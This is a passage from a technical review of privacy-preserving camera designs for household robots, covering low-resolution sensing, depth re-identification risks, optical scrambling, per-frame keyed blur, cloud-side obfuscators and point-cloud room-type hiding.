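The group also chose 16×16 because people seemed to prefer it. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) report two online surveys in *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences*. The first, from 2025, had 62 participants with an average age of 27. Of these, 66% would not let a robot see everything clearly in their private spaces, and 78% were uncomfortable with a robot capturing clear images of private information.

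The participants also compared ordinary colour images, depth images and segmentation maps of the same scene. 77% thought the colour images threatened privacy, while 67% thought depth images would protect private information and 52% thought segmentation maps would. Most preferred a camera that records at low resolution to software that blurs a sharp image afterwards. This supports ultra-low-resolution sensing over selective hiding, but the question was only about privacy, so participants did not have to weigh privacy against worse robot performance.

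Participants then looked at a face and an ID card at six resolutions, from 384×384 down to 8×8. The most common choice was 32×32 for basic protection and 16×16 for full protection. Fewer than 30% chose 16×16 for either picture, so there was no consensus on full protection.

The second survey tested whether the answer changes as a robot approaches. Its 149 participants, again with an average age of 27, saw still images from ten real robot runs, taken more than 3 metres, about 1 metre, and 30 to 45 centimetres from something private. For each distance, they chose the highest resolution at which the image no longer contained private information, and the highest at which the information was present but unrecognisable.

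On the first question, the usual answer was 32×32 at the farthest distance, 16×16 at 1 metre, and 16×16 or 8×8 up close. On the second, it stayed at 32×32 until the robot was very near, then fell to 16×16. The odds of choosing a stricter limit were about 7.6 times higher at the closest distance than at the farthest on the first question, and 10 times higher on the second. Huang and colleagues call these answers preferences, but participants judged what the images showed, not what they would accept in their own homes.

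Geometry explains the pattern. Suppose the camera's view is 60 degrees wide and a face is 15 centimetres across. At 3 metres the picture spans about 3.5 metres, so in an image 32 pixels wide the face covers one or two pixels. At 40 centimetres the picture spans 46 centimetres, and the face covers about ten. In an image 16 pixels wide it would still cover about five, which is more than Ryoo and colleagues assumed when they called such faces unidentifiable. The same resolution therefore protects people less at close range, which matters especially for a robot that can drive up to them.

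Huang and colleagues propose that the robot should lower its camera resolution as it gets closer to private things, with the user deciding how early and how far the resolution drops. A cautious user might set it to drop to 16×16 at 1 metre, while a more relaxed user could keep it at 32×32 until the robot is very close. They argue that this would fit into their existing navigation system, but they have not tested how well the robot would navigate this way.

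The proposal has two difficulties. To lower its resolution near a private object, the robot has to know that the object is there, and ultra-low-resolution sensing was supposed to make such detection unnecessary. The robot could instead adjust its resolution according to the distance to the nearest object, but it would then blur many harmless things. The camera must also be capable of the higher resolution, so an intruder who controls it could keep it at that setting. A sensor that cannot exceed 32×32 pixels would limit what the intruder could see.

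Both surveys reached mostly young adults, who may not be typical of the people who will live with these robots. *Is it always watching?* (2025), an interview study with 19 people about social robots for the home, distinguishes between robots bought for oneself, a child, an older adult and the whole household, because earlier research had found that people's concerns depend on who the robot is for. An older person who needs help after a fall might accept a sharper camera than a 27-year-old survey respondent would.

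### Adding sharp depth

A 16×16 colour image also gives a robot little information about distance, which it needs to build a 3D map. In September 2026 the Bonn group proposed adding a depth camera, which measures how far away each point is but records no colour or print. The system in *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from High-Resolution Depth and Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB* combines a sharp 640×480 depth image with a 16×12 colour image. One network extracts shapes from the depth image and uses them to help enlarge the colour image and label the scene. The depth image usually shows where an object such as a chair ends, which the earlier system had to estimate.

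On ScanNet, a standard collection of indoor scans, the combination of depth and 192 colour pixels reached an mIoU of 0.722. Depth alone reached 0.684, and a comparison system with sharp colour and sharp depth reached 0.712. The two systems used different networks, so this result does not show that coarse colour is better than sharp colour. On a second collection that neither had trained on, the combination fell to 0.412 and the system with sharp colour to 0.506. Most of the combination's accuracy comes from depth, and the colour pixels help to separate objects with similar shapes.

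The group also built a 3D map of a real room this way and asked a robot to find the chairs, sofa, tables and door. The map led to five of the six objects but also produced two false destinations. As before, they simulated the coarse colour images by shrinking sharp ones.

To test privacy, the group took 80 pictures of credit cards, passports, private chats and faces. Text-recognition software correctly read 331 pieces of text in the sharp colour images and none in the depth or 16×12 images. A vision-language model identified hair colour, eye colour and the presence of glasses with 95% accuracy from the sharp colour images and 0% from the other two types. The result for text is convincing. The 0% is suspicious, because even random guesses about glasses should often be right. The model probably declined to answer, which shows that it could not interpret the images but not that the information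 is missing from them.

Neither test measures whether someone could recognise a person from their shape. Huang, Pan and Bennewitz (2026) ran similar tests on depth images in *Depth-Only Open-Vocabulary 3D Semantic Segmentation For Privacy-Preserving Robotic Applications*. They acknowledge that depth may allow re-identification or recognition by gait, but do not analyse either.

Studies of re-identifying people from depth images have had worrying results. *Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification from Temporal Sequences with Transformer and Hungarian Optimization* (2026) recommends depth because it does not capture identifiable facial features, but then re-identifies people from overhead depth images alone. Delécluse, Wannous and Guimas (2026), in *ICPR 2026 Competition on Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification*, describe a contest to do this as accurately as possible. Their dataset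 shows 86 people walking under four cameras, with depth images of 640×480 pixels, the same size as in the Bonn system.

The best entry in the depth contest put the right person first in 98.86% of searches using depth alone. The median entry scored only about 31%, but an attacker needs just one good method. Another entry matched colour recordings to depth recordings with 99.84% accuracy, so someone with ordinary video of a person might be able to find them in a robot's depth data. The test set was small and everyone walked the same short path, so we don't know how well these methods would work across weeks or in a crowded city, but in a household of four, an attacker has only four people to tell apart. Delécluse and colleagues conclude that depth improves privacy but does not guarantee it.

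People may be identifiable by their faces even in depth data. In *Face in the Beam*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) scanned people from 0.6 to 1 metre away with a car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, and searched for them in a gallery of ordinary photographs. For ten people who had not appeared in training, the right person was among the top ten candidates about 23% of the time when they pooled the evidence for each identity. The risk varied widely, with two of the ten people making the list every time and five never making it. Lidar records a face much more sparsely than the depth camera they used for comparison, so a household robot with a depth camera might reveal more at the same distance.

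The obvious remedy is to lower the resolution of the depth image too, but the Bonn system gets most of its accuracy from sharp depth images. Nobody has yet shown how much of that accuracy would remain at a depth resolution too low to tell members of a household apart.

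## The case for scrambling the image before the sensor records it

An intruder who controls a robot's computer can copy an image before software blurs or shrinks it. Supporters of optical protection therefore want to obscure the image earlier, either in the lens, which malware cannot reshape, or in the analogue electronics that carry the sensor's signals before a converter turns them into numbers. *Pre-capture Privacy for Small Vision Sensors* (Pittaluga and Koppal, 2016) describes the idea as adding optics that filter sensitive data out of the incoming light. It also lists systems that recorded very little, such as one that tracked two people around a room with thermal motion sensors.

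Scrambling the image before the sensor records it suits robots because most of them don't need photographs. Adam Taras, an engineer who worked on a camera that does this, argues in the University of Sydney's *New privacy-preserving robotic cameras obscure images beyond human recognition* (2024) that household devices need only a few measurements to do their jobs. A camera could supply those measurements and leave out the rest.

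Researchers describe such a camera by its point spread function (PSF), the pattern into which its optics spread the light from a single scene point. The PSF is close to a dot for a well-focused lens and a disc for a defocused one. The camera replaces every point of the scene with a copy of this pattern, scaled by the point's brightness, and records the sum. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of the field, traces a progression from deliberate defocus to lenses whose shape is determined by training a neural network.

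### A freezer bag over the camera

The simplest design puts a translucent cover over the camera's existing lens, much as people put tape over their laptop cameras. In *Privacy-Preserving Pose Estimation for Human-Robot Interaction*, Xia, Tang and colleagues (2020) asked whether a robot could still read someone's body pose through such a cover. If so, a social robot could respond to gestures without recording a clear image of the person making them.

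The film scatters the light, so a person shows up as a soft shadow. A neural network then enhances the picture in three stages, restoring its overall structure, then the features a vision network would recognise, and finally the edges. OpenPose, a widely used program, marks the body's joints on the enhanced picture.

To test this, Xia and colleagues put one to three layers of freezer bag over one camera of a side-by-side pair and left the other clear. They filmed two actors reading, exercising and drinking at distances of 2 and 4 metres. With two layers, OpenPose found 96% as many body points as it did in the clear images, and 90% of those were within 10 pixels of the right place. With three layers, the figures were 95% and 89%. When they replaced the enhancement network with existing programs for correcting haze or dim light, fewer than 7% of the points were in the right place.

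There is much less evidence on privacy. Xia and colleagues used a general score of image quality, which got 37% worse with two layers and 48% worse with three, but it doesn't measure whether anyone could recognise the actors. The enhancement network also weakens the protection, because it is trained to make the covered picture look like the clear one. Someone who hacked the robot could copy the network's output, and the researchers did not test whether faces were identifiable in it.

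People in the room can see whether the cover is on, which is an advantage over every other design in this section.

### Destroying data before digitisation

In *Inherently privacy-preserving vision for trustworthy autonomous systems* (2024), Taras, Sünderhauf and colleagues at the University of Sydney and Queensland University of Technology seek a stronger guarantee. They want a camera from which an attacker cannot reconstruct an image, even with full remote access to the robot and the ability to read everything its computer holds.

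Each pixel of an ordinary sensor produces a voltage that depends on the light falling on it, and a converter turns the voltages into numbers. In the new design, optics filter the light, and analogue circuits process the voltages before conversion. Some of these operations destroy data. For example, if a circuit adds the voltages of four pixels, the software receives only the sum, which makes this a many-to-one transformation in hardware.

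The resulting distorted image works as a fingerprint of the view. A robot can use it to find its position without interpreting what it shows, as long as the same place produces a similar image each time and other places do not. Taras and colleagues tested four versions of the design on localization in simulation, and all four could do it. They altered pictures from an ordinary camera to resemble the new sensor's output, as Taras explained in an interview with the telecoms company Orange.

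The University of Sydney reports that the team also tried to hack its own design and could not reconstruct anything recognisable. This is only weak evidence, because the team was testing its own invention, and it has invited other researchers to try. A convincing attempt would have to exploit the robot's movement. A single sum of four pixels does not reveal the four values, but an attacker who drives the robot around could collect thousands of overlapping sums from slightly different positions, and together these might reveal much of the detail in the individual pixels.

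The camera is also still too big to fit in a vacuum cleaner. Taras told Orange that the prototype measured 30 by 30 centimetres and that the main obstacle to shrinking it was the optical filtering. The team hoped to do the filtering with a motorised mirror or a chip covered in tiny movable mirrors. Taras expects such cameras to cost manufacturers more, and considers them unsuitable for driverless cars because they discard details a car might need.

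### Lenses trained together with a task

Taras and colleagues chose which data to destroy, while other researchers determine this through training, by treating the lens as the first layer of a neural network.

Hinojosa, Niebles and Arguello (2021), in *Learning Privacy-preserving Optics for Human Pose Estimation*, describe the surface of a lens as a weighted sum of 350 standard shapes called Zernike polynomials, each of which causes a particular optical defect, such as defocus. For every training picture, their program calculates the PSF of the current lens, blurs the picture with it, adds sensor noise and passes the result to OpenPose. It then uses the errors to adjust both OpenPose and the 350 weights. Once training ends, the weights specify a lens that someone could make. Training minimises:

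total loss = β₁ × error in body joints − β₂ × difference from the sharp image

The constants β₁ and β₂ set the balance, and the minus sign means that distorting the picture lowers the loss. The formula has no term for faces. Hinojosa and colleagues started with terms for the points of the face, but these cancel out when the two halves of the loss are added. The lens therefore learns to distort anything that doesn't help to locate a joint.

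In simulation, the average precision of the poses (a score from 0 to 1) was 0.421 with a normal lens, 0.302 with the trained lens, 0.197 with a defocused lens and 0.067 with 32×32 images. The trained lens also gave better protection than the defocused one against an attacker who knew the lens's exact PSF. Hinojosa and colleagues found that a standard restoration method made a face recognisable in an image from the defocused lens, but not in one from their trained lens.

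Their prototype used a deformable mirror on a laboratory bench instead of that lens, and the mirror could produce only 15 of the 350 shapes. In their simulations, a lens with 15 shapes distorted the picture less and had an average precision of only 0.168, so the prototype shows that the principle works but not that the published figures would hold in hardware. All three researchers later worked with others to apply the method to action recognition in Hinojosa, Marquez and colleagues' *PrivHAR*, again with simulations and hardware tests. *Face De-Identification* reports that face recognition on PrivHAR's images was close to random.

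Depth, the distance to each object, is more useful to robots than pose. Tasneem, Milione and colleagues, in *Learning Phase Mask for Privacy-Preserving Passive Depth Estimation*, trained a phase mask, a thin transparent plate whose tiny variations in height delay light by different amounts. They trained the mask and a depth network together to estimate distance well and defeat a face-recognition network, then trained the face-recognition network to improve, and alternated between these two steps. Once the mask was final, they trained new attackers on its images, so that it could not succeed just by defeating the network used in its training.

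In the simulations, most of the privacy came from defocus and low resolution, while the mask mainly restored the robot's ability to estimate depth. At 64×64 pixels, a lens focused 10 centimetres in front of the camera, with no mask, cut face identification to 21.7% but gave poor depth estimates. Adding the trained mask brought depth estimation close to the best existing methods and left face identification almost unchanged, at 20.5%. With a mask trained only for depth, face identification rose to 40%. Cutting the sensor to 16×16 pixels reduced face identification to 5.3%, compared with 80.1% for sharp images, with little effect on depth estimation.

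Tasneem and colleagues also found a leak that a simpler simulation would have missed. About a tenth of the light passes through a phase mask without bending. If the lens focuses on the people in the room, this stray light forms a faint but sharp image of them. Setting the focus at 10 centimetres blurs that image too.

They then made the mask and fitted it inside a real lens. With the prototype, 83.7% of depth estimates were accurate, almost the same as in simulation. To measure privacy, they photographed 20 people and trained networks to judge whether two pictures showed the same person. They scored the networks by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a pair showing the same person gets a higher match score than a pair showing different people. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best network scored 0.59 on the prototype's images and 0.89 on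 images from a normal camera.

This is the best hardware evidence for a trained lens, but unlike the design, the prototype used a high-resolution sensor and shrank the images to 16×16 in software, as the Bonn group's robot did. An intruder could take the full-size images, and the simulations suggest that faces would be easier to identify in them. The simulated privacy tests also assumed that people were 1 to 10 metres away, but a robot can come closer.

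A trained lens is specialised in both what it preserves and what it hides. Dufraisse (2024), in *Physics Based Camera Privacy*, criticises such designs because they counter one specific threat and need many images for both the task and the attack, and proposes an alternative for autonomous driving. *Minimalist Vision with Freeform Pixels* (2025) does not specify a threat. Its cameras have pixels with trained shapes and take as few measurements as the task allows, on the principle that an attacker cannot misuse information the camera never measured.

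### The argument against fixed optics

In October 2026, Lian, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Imaging for Privacy-Preserving Visual Sensing*, argued that no lens or mask that stays the same can offer both privacy and a way to get the picture back. They describe a camera by the equation:

y = Hx + noise

Here x lists the brightness of every point in the scene, y lists the sensor's readings, and H is a table of how much light from each point reaches each pixel.

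Suppose a scene has two points, and H gives each pixel 60% of the light from the point in front of it and 40% from the other. If the points have brightness 10 and 30, the pixels read 18 and 22. The sum is still 40, but the difference has shrunk from 20 to 4. H has multiplied the sum by 1 and the difference by 0.2, and these multipliers are its singular values. Every H has one singular value for each independent pattern in the scene, which measures how strongly that pattern reaches the sensor.

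Anyone who knows H can undo this blur by dividing the recorded difference of 4 by 0.2. This gives the original difference of 20, which together with the sum of 40 gives the original values, 10 and 30. If the mixing is almost even, so that the second singular value is 0.01, the recorded difference is only 0.2. Sensor noise of 1 or 2 would hide it, and dividing by 0.01 would magnify that noise a hundredfold. If the mixing is exactly even, the singular value is 0 and the recording contains no information about the difference.

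Lian and colleagues express this as a limit on the information, in bits, that the readings carry about the scene:

information ≤ sum over all patterns of ½ log₂(1 + s² × P / σ²)

Here s is the singular value, P is the strength of the pattern in the scene, and σ² is the noise variance. If P is 100 times σ², a pattern with singular value 1 can carry about 3.3 bits, one with 0.2 about 1.2 bits, and one with 0.01 less than a hundredth of a bit.

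Anyone who knows H can use all the information the optics let through, whether they own the camera or have broken into it. A camera with fixed optics can therefore keep a detail from an intruder who knows H only by removing it permanently, which means the owner loses it too.

An image can look scrambled and still keep most of its information, as research on lensless cameras shows. These cameras replace the lens with a patterned mask that scatters light from each point in the scene across the whole sensor, so the raw reading looks like noise. *Privacy-Enhancing Optical Embeddings for Lensless Classification* (2022) warns that an attacker can reconstruct the scene with a good estimate of the point spread function (PSF), the pattern that a single point of light makes on the sensor. The attacker could get that estimate from leaked mask settings or by showing the camera suitable test scenes.

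An attacker can sometimes learn the PSF from the scene itself. A bright lamp in a dim room is close to a single point of light, so the sensor records a picture of the PSF. *OpEnCam* (Khan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) simulated this attack on earlier lensless designs. For a camera with several pinholes, the quality of the reconstructed images was 22.6 decibels, compared with 22.7 for someone who had the camera's key, the exact pattern of its mask. The paper's own design adds a second mask directly on the sensor, which dims each pixel by a different amount, and the same attack then reached only 16.3 decibels. The researchers also built a rough prototype, but it imitated the second mask by combining 16 exposures.

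Even so, Khan and colleagues concede that anyone who can collect enough pairs of scenes and readings will always be able to break this kind of optics. They rely on the attacker having no physical access to the camera, and on every camera having its own mask. A trained lens in a mass-produced robot has neither protection. An attacker could buy the same model, point it at a few thousand pictures and learn H. *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default* (2026), an audit of what lensless pictures of people's eyes reveal about their identity, sensibly assumes that the attacker knows the PSF.

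### Does a robot need the picture back?

Lian and colleagues accept that a fixed lens can suppress the sensitive patterns in an image and leave the rest, but they object that nobody can recover those patterns later. Their example is the owner of a holiday flat who wants a camera that protects the guests but can show who broke the furniture, and fixed optics cannot do both. A robot vacuum that uses its camera only to work out where it is does not have this conflict, because nobody needs to see the picture afterwards. Its lens can remove as much as the task allows, and the permanence of the loss is an advantage.

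For such a robot, the argument is more useful as a test. A design is safe against someone who knows H only if it makes private details weaker than the noise. If it only rearranges them, it depends on keeping H secret, and H will probably leak. Deliberate blurring, as in the depth camera, can pass this test for small facial features. A single-mask lensless camera fails it if it preserves enough detail for its owner to restore a good picture.

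Private details may also depend on the same patterns as the task, in which case no choice of H can separate them. A lens that preserves posture must also preserve much of the information that shows whether someone is eating, exercising or lying ill in bed. When Tasneem and colleagues trained a network to restore faces from simulated images, it got the eyes, nose and lips wrong but recovered hair colour and skin tone, because these are broad patterns like the ones that help with depth.

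Robot makers may also want the original images. iRobot wanted images from homes to train its object recognition, and engineers investigating a fall down the stairs would want to see what the robot saw. A fixed lens that blurs the image rules out both uses. It also limits future software, since an update cannot teach a robot to avoid cables that its lens blurs away.

### A different blur for every frame

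Lian and colleagues propose to keep the information but change H for every frame, which they call conditional imaging. Their camera has a spatial light modulator, a small panel that can delay the light by a different amount at each position. For each frame, the system:

- picks random strengths for 36 Zernike polynomials and sets the panel to the resulting pattern
- records the blurred image
- encrypts the 36 numbers, which serve as the key to that frame, and sends them separately to an authorised user

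Someone with the key can calculate the frame's PSF and restore the picture, while anyone else has to guess both the scene and the blur. The owner can release the keys to ten seconds of video and keep the rest of the day's video obscured. The blur must be wide enough to hide features such as eyes and mouths, but not so wide that the picture can't be restored even with the key.

*Privacy-Enhancing Optical Embeddings for Lensless Classification* had already suggested a programmable mask as a defence against leaked settings. Lian and colleagues built a prototype that changes for every frame and attacked it much more thoroughly than the earlier paper had. They projected face photographs from a standard collection, recorded them through the prototype, and tested each method on 2,578 images.

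| Method of restoring the face | PSNR (decibels) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| With the frame's key | 27.8 | 0.84 |
| SelfDeblur and GKPILE, without the key | 11.3 to 12.2 | about 0.13 |
| BlindDPS, without the key | about 14.9 | 0.58 |
| SwinIR, trained on pairs | 18.9 | 0.63 |
| UNet, trained on pairs | 19.8 | 0.66 |
| Restormer, trained on pairs | 21.1 | 0.63 |

The blind attacks, SelfDeblur, GKPILE and BlindDPS, estimate the blur and the face together, using only general knowledge of what images look like. The last three methods, which include Restormer, were trained on 10,304 pairs of sharp and obscured pictures, which the researchers assumed the attacker had collected through physical access to the camera. The best blind attack's score of 14.9 decibels therefore overstates the camera's protection against an attacker who has such pairs. Training on pairs closed about half the gap between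 that score and the score for restoration with the key, although Restormer's average squared error was still nearly five times the authorised user's.

Lian and colleagues tested whether the key to one frame could restore another by trying all ten keys on each of ten images. The right key gave between 25.2 and 29.0 decibels, and the other keys gave much worse pictures. The researchers also tried the lamp attack by adding a bright point to 500 indoor scenes. Restoration stayed poor at every brightness, because a dim point was hard to separate from the background and a very bright one obscured the rest of the scene. Even if a lamp did reveal the PSF, it would expose only one frame, because the PSF changes between frames.

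The researchers also tested whether a face-recognition network could tell if two restored faces belonged to the same person. With the key, the AUC was 0.91. The best attack, which used Restormer, reached 0.67. That figure counts only the restored images in which a face detector found a face, which favours the attacker. The detector found no faces in the raw images.

An AUC of 0.67 is still better than guessing, and an attacker who trained the recognition network on the imperfect faces that Restormer produces might do better. Lian and colleagues used an off-the-shelf network without this training, whereas Tasneem and colleagues retrained their attack models on images from their camera. The attacks in the table also use only one frame at a time. An attack that combines frames matters more for a robot, because a robot parked in a living room records the same sofa hundreds of times, each time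 through a different blur. Details that one blur suppresses may survive in the next, so changing the optics could help the attacker.

### Where to keep the key

Each frame is obscured with its own random setting, so a thief who gets the setting for one frame can restore only that frame, to about 27.8 decibels, as well as the owner can. A thief who gets the encryption key that protects the settings could do much more damage, because they could restore every recorded frame whose settings it protects, including footage stolen years earlier.

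An intruder on the camera's computer is a more basic problem. In the prototype, a computer controls the light panel, so it must hold each setting unencrypted before encrypting it. Anyone who controls that computer could copy the settings as it creates them, or stop the panel from changing. Optical protection was supposed to work even if the computer was compromised, and a fixed lens still works that way for any information it destroys. Conditional imaging gives up that advantage so that the owner can restore the pictures. A separate secure chip could choose the settings and control the panel, but the protection would then depend on the chip as well as the optics.

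A robot also has to act immediately on what it sees. If it holds the keys to restore each frame, an intruder can steal them along with the images. Without the keys, the same hallway looks different in every frame, which would make it harder to match the view to a stored map. Lian and colleagues report that software can count people and estimate crowd density from the raw images. They tested restoration and identification on projected photographs of faces, but did not test localization, navigation or any other robot task.

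## The case for keeping images on the robot and sending only what a task needs

Supporters of local processing would let the robot keep its sharp camera and see everything in the home, as long as it sends out only a task-specific version of what it sees. The Roomba pictures caused harm after they left the house, so this approach restricts what is sent out.

Xu and Ayday draw a boundary between the robot's own perception and everything that receives its output, such as a cloud planner, a log or a training set. What crosses the boundary depends on the receiver's task. A route planner needs the free floor space and a collision checker needs the shapes of obstacles, but neither needs the names of the objects. A program that sends the robot to the sofa only needs a target region, because the robot's own perception has already located the sofa. Floor plans and target regions contain no photographs,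 though they can still reveal a lot about a home.

When a robot leaves some of this perception to the cloud, ordinary encryption protects each picture on its way to the server, but the server must decrypt the picture before it can detect objects. The robot therefore needs to send data that the cloud's software can use but its staff cannot.

### A picture for the detector only

Antonazzi, Alberti and colleagues at the University of Milan designed an obfuscator for this purpose in *Privacy–Preserving Robotic Perception for Object Detection in Curious Cloud Robotics* (2025). Its encoder and decoder both run on the robot. The encoder turns the picture into a compact grid of numbers, and the decoder turns those numbers into a new image meant to look like noise to a person. The robot sends this image to the provider's object detector, which expects ordinary photographs and which the robot's owner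 cannot change.

The group trained the obfuscator by freezing the detector, feeding it obfuscated pictures and adjusting the obfuscator until the detector found the people in them. The training formula does not reward making the picture look different. Antonazzi's doctoral thesis, *The Challenge of Domain Shift in Real–World Robotic Vision* (2025), which describes the system in full, argues that such a reward would probably not work. A photographic negative, for instance, differs from the original at almost every pixel but hides very little.

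Privacy has to come instead from discarding whatever the detector doesn't need. Earlier researchers did this by limiting the encoder's output to very few numbers, which worked when the cloud only had to classify the whole picture but failed for detection. With 256 numbers per picture, the detector's average precision fell from 87 to 24 on a scale of 0 to 100, counting a detection as correct if its box had an intersection over union of at least 0.5 with the true one. With a much larger grid of numbers, average precision recovered to 76, but people and rooms were recognisable in the obfuscated pictures.

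Antonazzi explains the conflict with a simplified detector that uses only multiplication and addition:

loss = sum over all heads of ‖Hᵢ K x − Hᵢ K B A x‖²

Here x is the picture, A is the encoder and B is the decoder. K is the first stage of the detector, which reduces the picture to S independent features, and each Hᵢ is a head that scores one candidate box. The loss is zero only if every head gives the same scores for the obfuscated picture as for the original. A real detector scores thousands of boxes across the picture, and its heads together use all S features, so the encoder has to pass on at least S numbers.

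Suppose S is 1,000, but training counts only 20 heads, each scoring two classes, person and background. Those heads depend on at most 40 combinations of features, so the encoder can discard the other 960 without any loss. The Milan group solves this by counting only a few boxes in this way. For each person in a training picture, they pick the boxes that overlap the person best, which teaches the obfuscator what to keep. They also pick the boxes with the highest detector confidence among those that overlap the person badly, which teaches it not to cause false alarms.

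The proof doesn't fully cover the real system, because different boxes matter in each picture, and over thousands of pictures they may involve most of the detector's heads. The evidence that the method works is therefore experimental.

The attacker in these experiments works for the cloud provider and wants to recover the original pictures. Antonazzi gave the attacker a network of the same design as the obfuscator, trained on pairs of original and obfuscated pictures, and trained a new one for each version of the obfuscator. It is sensible to assume an attacker could have this access for any mass-produced robot. The table shows detection accuracy and the quality of the attacker's reconstructions, scored here from 0 to 100 with a version of SSIM that compares pictures at several scales. COCO is a standard collection of everyday photographs. The robot pictures are about 250 frames from a Giraff-X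 service robot as it drove around a university building.

| What the cloud receives | Detection, COCO | Reconstruction, COCO | Detection, robot | Reconstruction, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 87 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Obfuscated, trained on all boxes | 76 | 69 | 87 | 81 |
| Obfuscated, 4 good and 4 bad boxes per person | 69 | 53 | 85 | 61 |
| Obfuscated, 2 good and 2 bad boxes per person | 64 | 46 | 83 | 54 |

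On the robot, counting four boxes of each kind instead of all of them lowered detection by only two points and made the reconstructions much worse. The drop in detection is larger when compared with the original pictures, and larger still by a stricter measure that requires the detector to be at least 75% confident and to place its box accurately. By that measure, the detector found 95% of people in the original pictures, 80% with four boxes of each kind and 67% with two. False alarms also fell, from 19 per 100 people in the original pictures to 11 with four boxes and 5 with two. A robot with a separate obstacle sensor might be able to tolerate the missed people, but one that relies on the detector to avoid people could not.

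Antonazzi reports that the attacker could not restore body shapes, clothing colours or the background in the robot's pictures. A second attacker, trained to focus on edges, did about as well. But both used the same network design and restored one picture at a time, and the thesis does not test whether a face-recognition network or an acquaintance could identify anyone in the results. The provider also always learns how many people are in view and where they are, because its task is to find them.

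The obfuscator also has to suit the task. A robot that has been using the cloud to find people will need a new obfuscator if it has to find medicine bottles instead. Broader tasks may also lose more accuracy. When the group trained an obfuscator to preserve four types of vehicle, average precision on COCO fell from 77 to 48. Deconinck, Wang and colleagues take a similar approach with a small network that runs on a camera and keeps what a publicly available detector needs to find pedestrians.

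The obfuscator needs little enough computation to make offloading detection worthwhile. On the Giraff-X's small graphics processor, it processed 5 pictures a second, or 16 in a slimmer version, while the detector processed one. A Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap hobby computer, obfuscated one picture every two seconds but could not finish a detection in a reasonable time. The obfuscator would compare less favourably with a smaller detector made for weak hardware, because the robot would then not have to send pictures.

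### What a segmentation map hides

What the Milan obfuscator removes depends on its training, so it is hard to say exactly what is lost. This is easier to work out for a segmentation map. A colour pixel can have about 16.7 million values, but a pixel in a map with 20 labels can have only 20. A red sofa and a green one of the same shape produce the same map, and so do a bank statement and a blank sheet of paper.

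This makes segmentation a many-to-one transformation, and *Privacy-Preserving Structureless Visual Localization via Image Obfuscation* points out that nobody can uniquely reverse it. The segmentation map omits the colour of a car and the details of a face. An attacker could use a generative model to fill in a plausible face, but any other face with the same outline would fit the map equally well.

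A segmentation map keeps the outlines in an image and labels them, so a map of the Roomba picture would show a person-shaped region above a toilet-shaped one, each labeled as such.

The same paper, from a group at the Czech Technical University in Prague, also tests maps whose regions have no labels. These come from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which divides a picture into regions without identifying their contents. To map the whole picture, the software places a grid of points over it, and SAM outlines the region around each point. If a point lands on a large printed letter, SAM may outline the letter, and a row of such outlines can spell out a word. A finer grid catches smaller letters. A map with a fixed list of labels is less likely to reveal text this way, since the list has no label for a letter.

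To fix this, the group first runs a text detector and ignores any grid points that fall on text. This brings back the main weakness of selective hiding, because text that the detector misses can still appear in the map. The group could have avoided the problem by using only labelled maps, but the finer SAM maps helped the server work out the camera's position more accurately.

Besides the map, their system sends a numerical summary of the picture, which it uses to find stored pictures of roughly the same place. This summary is normally computed from the original, sharp picture. The researchers consider it unlikely that anyone could recover more from it than the type of scene, such as a bathroom or a living room, though they also tried computing it from obscured pictures. But for some people, the type of room is private too.

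### Hiding what kind of room it is

Depth cameras and lidar produce a point cloud, a set of measured 3D positions, whose shapes can show what a room is for. Farrukh, Mohamed and colleagues demonstrated this with LocIn, an attack that uses a mixed-reality headset's 3D map to infer what type of indoor place the user is in.

*RoboShape* (Baser, Sozen and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove this information without moving or deleting any points, while keeping what a robot needs to recognise furniture. The software divides the point cloud into small cells called voxels, and an existing network, Sonata, describes each voxel with 512 numbers. A small additional network reduces these to 64, and the robot sends only those.

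Training the small network maximises:

λ × I(numbers sent; object) − μ × I(numbers sent; room type)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The weights λ and μ set the balance between usefulness and privacy. Nobody can calculate I exactly for such complicated data, so Baser and colleagues train another network, F, to estimate it. F receives some real pairs, such as the numbers for a voxel and the type of room it came from, and some pairs with shuffled room types. The estimate is:

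I ≈ average of F over real pairs − log(average of e^F over shuffled pairs)

If the numbers contain no information about the room type, F cannot distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones, and the estimate stays near zero. Training alternates between F, which learns to detect traces of the room type, and the small network, which learns to remove them. In theory the estimate is a lower bound, so a low value may mean only that F was too weak to detect the remaining traces.

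Baser and colleagues then trained separate classifiers to recognise furniture and room type on three collections of indoor scans. The table gives their AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Collection | Furniture, original | Furniture, RoboShape | Room type, original | Room type, added noise | Room type, RoboShape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScanNet | 0.990 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.607 |
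| Matterport3D | 0.980 | 0.922 | 0.999 | 0.915 | 0.483 |
| ARKitScenes | 0.967 | 0.961 | 0.989 | 0.852 | 0.659 |

The method is clearly better than adding random noise, which hid less about the room and hurt furniture recognition more. But these results are for individual voxels, and a server would receive the whole scan, which in ScanNet can have more than 300,000 voxels. If each voxel reveals even a little about the room, an attacker who combines them all may do much better than 0.607.

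A more basic objection is that RoboShape cannot hide a bedroom from a server that is allowed to recognise a bed, because beds are usually in bedrooms. Baser and colleagues' own data show strong links of this kind between furniture and room type. RoboShape can remove signs of the room type that are unrelated to the furniture, but a server that recognises the bed doesn't need them.

Results were more mixed for a simulated robot. When it had to drive to a wall using RoboShape's numbers, it reached about 69% of its original success rate. In a second test, its destination depended on whether it was in a bedroom, and its successes fell from about 52 to 19. Baser and colleagues attribute this fall to the hidden room type, but some of it probably comes from worse navigation. The same proportional loss as in the first test would have reduced successes to about 36.

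Baser and colleagues say that their method offers no formal guarantee and that an attacker with outside information might recover part of the room type. They also did not try to rebuild the scan from the 64 numbers. That attack is worth testing because Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *CONCRETIZER*, developed an inversion attack that restores 3D point clouds.

### Computing on encrypted images

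The methods so far send the cloud readable data and rely on the private part being missing or hard to recover. Secure computation instead sends data that the cloud cannot read. It has two main forms.

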